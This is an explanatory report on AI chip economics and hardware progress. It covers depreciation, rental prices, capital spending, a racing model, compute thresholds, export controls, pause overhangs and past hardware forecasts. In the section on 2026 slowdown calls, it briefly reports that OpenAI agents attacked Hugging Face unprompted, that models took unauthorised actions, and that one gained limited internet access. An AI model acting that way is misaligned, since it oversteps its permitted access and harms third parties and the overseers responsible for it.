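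Cheaper hardware cannot explain such a short lag. At the rates in the example above, and with constant budgets, a developer four months behind would have to spend about 60 per cent as much as the leader. Some developers of open models have large budgets, and others save money by training on the output of stronger models. When a well-funded company releases a model's parameters, everyone else gets the model without paying to train it. A developer of closed models has a strong reason to hurry if a rival gives away a similar model within months, but this pressure comes mainly from the rival's decision to release it.

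### How quickly do AI chips lose their value?

When price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year, a three-year-old chip provides about 30 per cent as much performance per dollar as a new one (1 ÷ 1.49³). If its owner paid $30,000, a rival can now buy the same performance for about $9,000. The rival can charge customers less and still recover its costs, so the owner hopes to have already earned back most of the $30,000. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, recommends this replacement value as a direct measure of obsolescence and competitive pressure.

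The $30,000 is already spent, so running the obsolete chip still makes sense as long as it earns more than its electricity, space and upkeep cost. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that uses one kilowatt, including cooling, costs 8 cents an hour to power. An owner short of electricity or space has a stronger reason to replace the chip, because a newer one would earn more from the same amount of either.

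Companies and investors disagree about how to account for this loss of value. Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over its expected useful life. A $30,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to a company's expenses over three years, or $5,000 a year over six. With a six-year life, it is still listed at $15,000 in the accounts after three years, above its replacement value of $9,000.

Large technology companies used to assume that servers lasted three or four years, but most now assume five or six. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, calls extending the assumed lifespan "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that it will understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry bases his case on Nvidia's product cycle of 12 to 18 months, which he thinks shortens the economic life of each generation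 of chips (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded, because useful life means how long a particular company expects to use a machine, so two companies can honestly choose different figures. A company that replaces its servers after three years should also subtract their expected resale value from their cost when calculating depreciation. An estimate that is too long eventually produces a visible loss. In early 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI technology, and recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it retired early.

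At about the same time, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years. This raised its 2025 profit by $2.59 billion, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026).

The chips last long enough for either estimate. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) notes that Google's cloud service withdrew its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, and that operators of two other groups of GPUs replaced fewer than 1 per cent of them a year. But Zeoli thinks GPUs earn much more when they are new, a difference that equal yearly charges do not reflect. Rajgopal adds that an old chip can keep working even if it was a poor investment.

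These accounting choices don't change how much cash a company has. They affect competition only if higher reported profits help executives defend their spending, and no one in the dispute has presented direct evidence of that.

### What old chips rent for

Rents on old chips rose for most of 2026, even though the Blackwell generation had become common, which suggests that obsolescence was not putting owners under strong pressure. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January and H200 rents 160 per cent. Even the A100, a 2020 design, had become more expensive to rent. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that by late November H100 rents were nearly 60 per cent higher than a year earlier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that an H100 was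 worth more than it had been the year before.

Over a longer period, the pattern looks more like ordinary ageing. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares the median prices that cloud companies advertised in October 2024 and November 2026.

| Chips | October 2024 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced in 2024 or later | $2.12 an hour | $5.45 an hour | +157% |
| Introduced from 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
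| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The rise in the top row is partly due to the arrival of powerful new chips, such as the B300, after October 2024. Even so, only the oldest group became cheaper. In a shortage, the rent on a chip can rise even as better ones appear, because customers who cannot get a new chip will pay for an old one. Nvidia's finance chief said in August that the shortage would last at least until the end of the company's 2028 financial year, although Nvidia benefits when customers believe this.

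Signs of a reversal appeared in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply". According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, an executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's newest chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. Hourly rents for Nvidia's B200 chip, which are easier to check, fell by only 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November.

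聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* reports that some AI companies are trying to resell rented computing power they do not need. But three firms that track rental prices still described them as fairly stable in early December. Their data come mostly from smaller cloud companies, and private long-term contracts cover much of the market, so it is too early to say that the shortage is over. If it ends, owners of older chips will have to compete on price with owners of newer ones, and obsolescence will matter much more than it did for most of 2026.

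### Buying before rivals do

Large companies now commit money to chips and sites years before they can use them. The table compares their capital spending forecasts, which also cover buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The 2025 figures come from reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο*, and the 2026 figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Company | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
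|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $125 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $91–93 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $70–72 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $94 billion (year to June 2026) | $170 billion |
| All four | over $380 billion | $720–740 billion |

Part of the increase went on higher prices for components such as memory. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell by 70 per cent to $62 billion over twelve months. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

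Executives have said they fear building too little. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. In October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient but was not possible.

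Improving hardware does not create this fear, and it should make companies more cautious about buying early. Suppose a company can order $10 billion worth of chips for next year. If customers do not appear, the chips stand idle for a year. With price-performance improving by 49 per cent, the same performance will then cost $6.7 billion, so the company has lost $3.3 billion. If customers do appear, having the chips earns it an extra $5 billion. The order is worthwhile if the chance p of finding customers satisfies

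5p > 3.3(1 − p),

which means a chance above 40 per cent. If hardware improved by only 10 per cent a year, the idle chips would lose $0.9 billion and a 15 per cent chance would be enough. Pichai's reasoning fits this calculation, because he argued that surplus infrastructure would stay useful for years.

Companies buy early mainly because supply is limited and construction is slow. However fast the technology improves, a developer that waits for proof of demand may find that others have taken the chips, memory and electricity. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* describes this in China, where rents on five-year H200 contracts rose as customers put securing enough chips ahead of fixing a price.

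Some developers can limit the risk by leasing. Anthropic and Google rent computing power from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also runs Colossus. NOWnews reports that they can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period. Their early commitments are therefore smaller than the size of the deals suggests, and SpaceX carries more of the risk that its chips will become outdated.

### A model of an AI race

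Competition matters for safety if developers take more risks to stay ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

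A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind which team wins safely. When e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to cut its safety further if

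s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 results in a 70 per cent risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 results in a 90 per cent risk. When e is 0.5, the same leads result in risks of 40 and 80 per cent.

More teams and more enmity usually make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut safety just enough to stay ahead. If enmity (e) is 1 and two teams' capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 50 per cent when neither team knows either team's capability and 67 per cent when both teams know both.

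The model does not include hardware growth. It assumes that capabilities stay fixed during the race, that teams cannot spend more to improve them, that more safety always means less speed, and that only one team wins. These assumptions fit a single race to a decisive technology better than a market in which companies release models every few weeks and several of them make money.

In the model, the effect of better hardware on risk depends on whom it helps. If better chips raised every developer's capability by the same amount, neither the leads nor the risk would change. If they multiplied every capability by the same factor, the leads would grow, and leaders could be safer without falling behind. If they let more teams enter with a real chance of winning, the risk would usually rise. The danger in the model comes from close rivals, so cheaper computing adds to it only where wider access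 brings new developers near the frontier.

### What happened when chips stopped getting cheaper

Spending on chips grew rapidly from early 2023 to mid-2024 even though price-performance was nearly flat, which suggests that falling hardware costs were not the main cause of the rush for chips. The table uses Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales to separate growth in spending from improvement in price-performance. The last two periods overlap by one quarter.

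| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q1 2024 | 5.9-fold | 1.03-fold | 6.1-fold |
| Q1 2024 to Q1 2025 | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for about 98 per cent of the growth in the first period and 43 per cent in the last. Spending grew fastest when performance per dollar was almost flat, and slowest when performance per dollar was improving fastest.

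This counts against the claim that each improvement in hardware sets off a new round of competition, but three periods are too few to be conclusive. Spending started from a low level in 2023, which made rapid growth easier. Manufacturing limits may have held back purchases of Blackwell chips in 2025. The H100 provided about 27 per cent more performance per dollar than the A100 in early 2023, and its rated speed doesn't reflect some of its advantages for language models. Some buyers may have wanted it for those reasons, even though the average barely moved.

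Decades of earlier progress had also made large language models affordable. The test shows that a rush for chips can happen without rapid hardware improvement in the same year, but it doesn't show that the rush could have happened with the computers of 1990.

### Demand, investors and national rivalry

Demand for AI services fits the timing better. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT. In early 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter, and SemiAnalysis lists the popularity of Anthropic's models among the reasons H100 rents rose by 40 per cent. Google's cloud business had over $460 billion in undelivered contracted work, nearly twice as much as three months earlier, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a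 crucial report card* that third-quarter results again showed strong demand alongside enormous spending.

Demand is hard to separate from investment, because AI developers buy much of their computing power with investors' money. SemiAnalysis lists fund-raising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer laboratories as a separate cause of the shortage. Customers' spending may also be growing more slowly than these contracts imply. 聯合新聞網, citing TechCrunch, reports that two measures of spending on AI had levelled off, partly because customers did not use enough extra tokens to make up for lower prices. If so, chip owners would need longer to recover their costs.

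Shareholders have not rewarded companies simply for spending more. In April 2026 Alphabet and Meta each added $10 billion to their budgets on the same day. Alphabet's shares rose by 6.6 per cent because it could show growing cloud sales, while Meta's fell by more than 6 per cent. Meta raised its budget despite that risk, which suggests that its managers feared falling behind more than they feared a lower share price. Lee Sustar, a Forrester Research analyst quoted in Business Standard, thinks companies keep making these bets because the payoff from leading in AI seems so high.

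AI developers can keep spending on hardware only while they can finance it. Epoch AI projected in June that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, although in August it did not expect financing to be the immediate limit on growth. By early December, OpenAI was reportedly struggling to raise $20 billion, after first seeking $30 billion. If financing becomes the limit, spending could slow even while chips continue to improve.

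National rivalry is another motive, but its effect on company budgets is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. US export controls limit China's access to the best chips, so progress at Nvidia can widen this gap. A wider gap gives China more reason to build up its own chip industry. American executives mostly justify their budgets to shareholders by pointing to customers and revenue. Rivalry with China probably affects the two governments' policies more than it affects how many chips Amazon or Google orders.

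## How does hardware progress affect regulation and attempts to slow AI?

Rules that specify a fixed amount of computing power go out of date as chips improve. Each year, a fixed threshold for training compute covers more models, and a fixed limit on chip exports leaves a rival further behind. Cheaper chips also make a long pause in training harder to enforce, but the delays AI companies announced in 2026 were too short for this to matter much. People who called for a slowdown that year mostly cited competition and AI's growing role in AI research as reasons, rather than better hardware.

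### Why a compute threshold ages

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risks", and its developer has extra duties. Training compute is a convenient test because it roughly tracks capability and developers can estimate it before training begins.

GPT-4 used about twice this much compute and cost an estimated $40 million in hardware and energy, so a run exactly at the threshold would have cost about $20 million. If price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year, that cost halves every 1.7 years and falls to $2 million in about six. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance per dollar improves more slowly for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, at 41 per cent a year, in which case the tenfold fall would take 6.7 years. At either rate, developers with much smaller budgets can gradually afford a run at the threshold (the access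 effect).

Better methods also weaken the threshold, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls threefold a year, a model that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP two years ago now takes 10^25. Its developer can stay just below the threshold with a model that would once have been far above it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The first known example was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The median scenario has 10 such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 total is 61 if spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and 528 if it reaches $1 trillion.

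Because the EU's threshold is lower, it must cover more models than this. The projection also includes only notable models, such as influential, widely used or state-of-the-art ones. It counts a model and its later variants as one, so a regulator that counted every variant would have more models to supervise.

Better hardware is a minor cause of the growth in training compute. In the median scenario, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, which accounts for 17 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from investment, which grows about threefold a year. Epoch AI found that uncertainty about hardware affected its projections much less than uncertainty about spending did.

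### Updating the threshold

Regulators can either expand to supervise hundreds of models or change the threshold as technology advances. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission would first have to decide what to keep constant. The table shows where a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would stand after three years under four policies. It assumes that each year price-performance improves by 49 per cent, frontier training compute grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient.

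| What stays constant | Threshold after three years | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of FLOP | 10^25 | Covers many models far behind the frontier |
| Hardware cost of a run | 3.3 × 10^25 | Still covers more models as budgets grow |
| Distance behind the largest run | 1.25 × 10^27 | Exempts models as capable as those it once covered |
| Capability of the models covered | 3.7 × 10^23 | Covers far more models, many from small developers |

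A regulator that wants to watch only the leading developers would have to raise the threshold 125-fold, while one concerned about a particular dangerous capability would have to cut it to one twenty-seventh, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

Rules that apply to small developers are contentious. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, objects that the audits and assessments proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He says they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards.

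Some proposals avoid counting FLOP. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that AI companies devote a minimum share of their compute to safety work, with auditors checking the allocation. A minimum share does not go out of date when chips improve, because the amount it requires grows with a company's total compute. The government would adjust the minimum according to measured capabilities, possibly using the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a developer can test a model's capabilities only after at least partly training it, and the uncertainty in a typical index score equals more than half a year of recent progress.

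### Holding a rival to older chips

The US government has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions are an attempt to keep Chinese developers at an earlier point on the hardware curve while American developers move ahead. They rate each chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

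Nvidia's B300 can do 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so it scores 56,000. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to its restricted chips but had slower links. In 2023 the government banned those too and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. In 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory.

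Under the rules of January 2025, the H20 was the best Nvidia AI chip that China could buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's B300 scored 23.6 times as high. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let approved customers buy the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the sales, a change that could cut the gap to 3.54 times. Nvidia's chips surpassed the level allowed under the earlier limit in 2020 and the level allowed under the new one in 2024. In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules and began to consider licences for such chips case by case.

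A fixed export limit becomes stricter over time. If the performance of Nvidia's best chips keeps growing by 62 per cent a year, a 3.54-fold gap between those chips and the limit will grow to about ninefold in two years.

Buyers can partly make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The B300 offered 5.16 times as much performance per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. The gap with the H200 equals about 2.4 years of improvement at 49 per cent a year, and a rich company could pay the difference if it could get enough chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said that "money has never been the problem" and that the bans on advanced chips are. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, also cites his estimate that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four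 times as much computing power for the same results.

Controls on chipmaking equipment act more directly on Moore's law, because they stop Chinese manufacturers from making smaller transistors. China's leading maker of processors, SMIC, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and CSIS says this has kept it at the 7-nanometre generation for years. The controls affect the number of chips China can make as well as their quality. Huawei's best AI chip is only slightly less powerful than the H200, but Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that Chinese companies such as Huawei had 5.3 per cent as much production capacity as Nvidia in 2025 and would have 2.2 per cent as much in 2027. Allowing sales of the H200 may therefore help China more by increasing its supply of chips than by improving its best chip.

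Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the controls can preserve a gap for long. Chinese developers can rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and the controls give Chinese firms a strong reason to develop their own chips. The researchers compare the policy with Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop Britain's rivals from industrialising. The comparison is imperfect because a copied loom stayed useful for decades, whereas by the time a chipmaker has copied today's best process, the leaders may have a better one. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says the controls have helped democratic countries keep a substantial lead in compute.

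The United States is several years ahead of China in chips, but this has not given it an equally long lead in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work, for example by training on the output of American models.

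In 2026 export controls also began to affect finished models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with them, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. These restrictions depended on the models' capabilities, so cheaper training does not weaken them the way it weakens a compute threshold.

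### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Opponents of a pause in AI training argue that it would create a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power larger than current AI systems use. Developers would stop training larger models, but chips would keep improving. If compute per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year, a dollar would buy 2.2 times as much compute after two years (1.49²). The first models trained after the pause could be far more capable than the last ones before it, with no intermediate models to give people time to adapt.

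The size of the jump depends on what else continues during the pause. Each year without a pause, training compute grows fivefold and better methods might make each operation three times as useful, so useful compute would grow 15-fold. The table compares the jump after a two-year pause with this normal pace.

| What continues during the pause | Possible jump in useful compute | Time needed at the normal pace |
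|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 2.2-fold | 3.5 months |
| Cheaper chips and better methods | 20-fold | 13 months |
| Cheaper chips, better methods and higher spending | 225-fold | 24 months |

Cheaper chips alone would therefore offset less than four months of a two-year pause. Developers would see that gain immediately only if they had already bought the new chips, because a large data centre takes one to three years to build.

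The last row is the serious case, because developers would resume exactly where they would have been without a pause. Companies would have little reason to keep spending more on chips for training they were not allowed to do. But they also buy chips to serve customers, and they could switch many of those to training when the pause ended. Some overhang already exists, since the largest company-owned supercomputers have had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

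A pause could also slow the improvement of chips. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, reports that manufacturers already hesitate to expand because factories are expensive and slow to build, and because earlier booms left them with too much capacity. If a pause lowered their expected sales, they would have another reason to hold back. If price-performance then improved by only 20 per cent a year, a dollar would buy 1.44 times as much compute after two years instead of 2.2 times. Strong demand for existing models would reduce this effect.

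Governments could also limit the number of chips that companies buy, not just the training they do. This would prevent most of the overhang, but it would also leave less computing power for customers. Enforcement would get harder over time, because inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. If chip speeds grow by 36 per cent a year, about 700 chips could do the same work five years later. For restrictions that last for years, this growing difficulty is a better reason than the overhang to think that improving hardware makes AI harder to slow down.

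### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI progress. It warns that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and it does not mention hardware.

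Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but it gains by continuing whatever the others do. This dilemma exists regardless of how fast chips are.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He also warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide.

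Amodei sees restricting China's access to hardware as a way to make a slowdown safer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that China must not overtake the US and its allies, and he supports limits on the AI chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he thinks the American lead limits how much democratic countries can slow down. On this reasoning, holding China to older chips gives American companies more time.

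ChinaTalk argues that the US could slow down alone and probably keep its lead, partly because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, a company that gave up half its compute would lose about five months. That is most of the current American lead, so the argument also depends on Chinese developers slowing down when they have fewer new American models to learn from.

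Chip controls may also make the third of Amodei's steps harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers". President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The companies' own pauses in 2026 were short and unrelated to hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, but Fortune (2026) reported in September that both were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time. Later that month, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after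 security overhaul* (2026).

Amodei announced in a second essay on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to stricter safety requirements rather than an incident, and that smaller research projects were continuing. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing eleven days before the essay, so it was willing to accept at least a short delay despite pressure from new shareholders.

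Amodei also proposed principles for federal law, including what *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. One suggestion is that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called the same day for shared limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence.

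Neither proposal uses a fixed number of FLOP, so neither would become outdated as a compute threshold does. A waiting period is easier to enforce, because regulators can measure 90 days more reliably than they can compare a machine's intelligence with a person's. The hardware overhang is also a weak objection to delays this short, because price-performance improving at 49 per cent a year gains about 5 per cent in six weeks and 10 per cent in 90 days.

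By early December, Congress had not turned any of this into law. Ya Libnan reports that the only agreement was the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September. Anthropic's delay therefore depends on Anthropic alone, and Amodei has said the company will extend it if security has not improved enough by January.

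## How well do hardware trends forecast AI, and how long can they last?

Forecasters have predicted the price of computing fairly well, but a forecast of AI also depends on how much computing AI needs, how much companies spend on it and how fast methods improve. An influential forecast from 2020 was close on prices and spending but badly underestimated how fast methods would improve. The errors in some older forecasts partly cancelled out. The computing power available for AI will probably keep growing quickly until about 2028, because companies are already building the data centres. After that, growth will depend mainly on whether AI earns enough to pay for more.

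### From the brain to a date

The usual method has three steps. A forecaster estimates how much computing power human-level performance requires, extends the trend in price-performance, and finds the year when the required power becomes affordable. If $1,000 buys P operations per second today, a human-level machine needs R, and price-performance grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

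ln(R ÷ P) ÷ ln g.

If g is 1.49, the recent rate for AI chips, a tenfold error in R moves the date by almost six years.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second.

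As a check on his estimate, Moravec noted that the chess computer Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov while working at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. He thought it plausible that a brain playing chess uses only a thirtieth of its power effectively. The check is weak, because a different guess about that fraction would have supported a different estimate.

Moravec observed that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He expected a $1,000 machine to reach 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. He allowed more time for the software, predicting in *Rise of the Robots* that robots would begin to rival human intelligence only by 2050.

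The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a larger estimate and a faster trend. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second, or 10^19 for a simulation that models every nerve cell in detail. An appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives the curve he fitted to twentieth-century computers:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11).

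The exponent in Kurzweil's curve itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023, when the curve reaches 10^16. Kurzweil argues that better computers help engineers learn how to build the next ones. This feedback alone would produce ordinary exponential growth, but he also assumes that the resources people devote to computing grow exponentially, which makes the growth faster than exponential.

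Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, a date he had already given in 1999. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he calls processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and expects engineers to get the software by scanning and copying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he never measured progress in understanding the brain in a way that would show this understanding arriving on time.

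In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to *train* a human-level system, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the power needed to run one. She took a weighted average of several "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs and the computation all animal brains have performed over evolutionary history. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. The table includes her median date, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports it. Effective compute means training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

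| Forecast | Compute for human-level AI | Assumed growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second | Price-performance doubles about every year | Hardware in the 2020s, AI by 2050 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | Price-performance doubles every year | Hardware in 2019, AI by 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations per second | Doubles about every year, and speeding up | Hardware in 2023, AI by 2029 |
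| Cotra, 2020 | Average of several training estimates | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | AI in 2053 |

### What $1,000 buys

An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and performs about 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit format, so $1,000 bought about 3.3 × 10^13 operations per second. At 49 per cent growth a year, $1,000 buys Moravec's 10^14 in about 2026. His hardware forecast was therefore good, although an AI chip reaches this speed only on matrix arithmetic, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

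The same chip fell short of Kurzweil's 2005 forecast by a factor of 300. If computing per dollar grows at 49 per cent a year, $1,000 will not buy 10^16 operations per second until about 2037. His 1999 forecast, for a device costing about $6,000, was no more accurate. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, compares it with an Apple desktop computer and finds that the computer fell short by a factor of about 1,000. The H100 provides more computing per dollar than a desktop, but even at its price, $6,000 bought only a hundredth of what Kurzweil had predicted for four years earlier.

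Kurzweil's starting point was sound, and nearly all of his error came from assuming that progress would keep speeding up. His curve gives about 5 × 10^10 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2005. Steady growth of 49 per cent a year from there would have given 6 × 10^13 in 2023, within a factor of two of the H100.

Moravec also hoped for faster progress, but his forecast required less of a speedup. In *Rise of the Robots* he mentions a new $1,600 laptop that ran 500 million instructions per second. Getting from there to 10^14 instructions per second for $1,000 takes about 18 doublings. Doubling every year would have reached that level in 2017, and doubling every 18 months would reach it in 2026.

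Moravec's earlier forecasts show how errors can cancel out. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second by 2020 or 2030. This was too pessimistic. By 2012, that speed cost about $3,000 using the $500 graphics cards that trained AlexNet. In the 1990s he raised the required speed tenfold and cut the target price tenfold, so his forecast required 100 times more computing per dollar. But computing costs had started to fall faster, so his date stayed at about 2030.

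### Enough hardware, but no human-level AI

A hardware forecast can be right even when the AI expected from that hardware doesn't arrive. Moravec expected supercomputers to exceed his estimate of the brain's computing power within a decade, and they did, but no human-level AI followed. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about compute trends, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is 72,000 times Moravec's estimate and 720 times Kurzweil's from 2005, yet GPT-4 was still far from matching people at everything.

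One reason is that training a model takes far more computing than running it. A computer performing 10^14 operations per second would take about 6,300 years to train GPT-4. But running a model with 30 billion parameters at 100 tokens a second takes only about 6 × 10^12 operations per second, well within Moravec's estimate. Cheap hardware can therefore run capable models that only rich companies could have trained.

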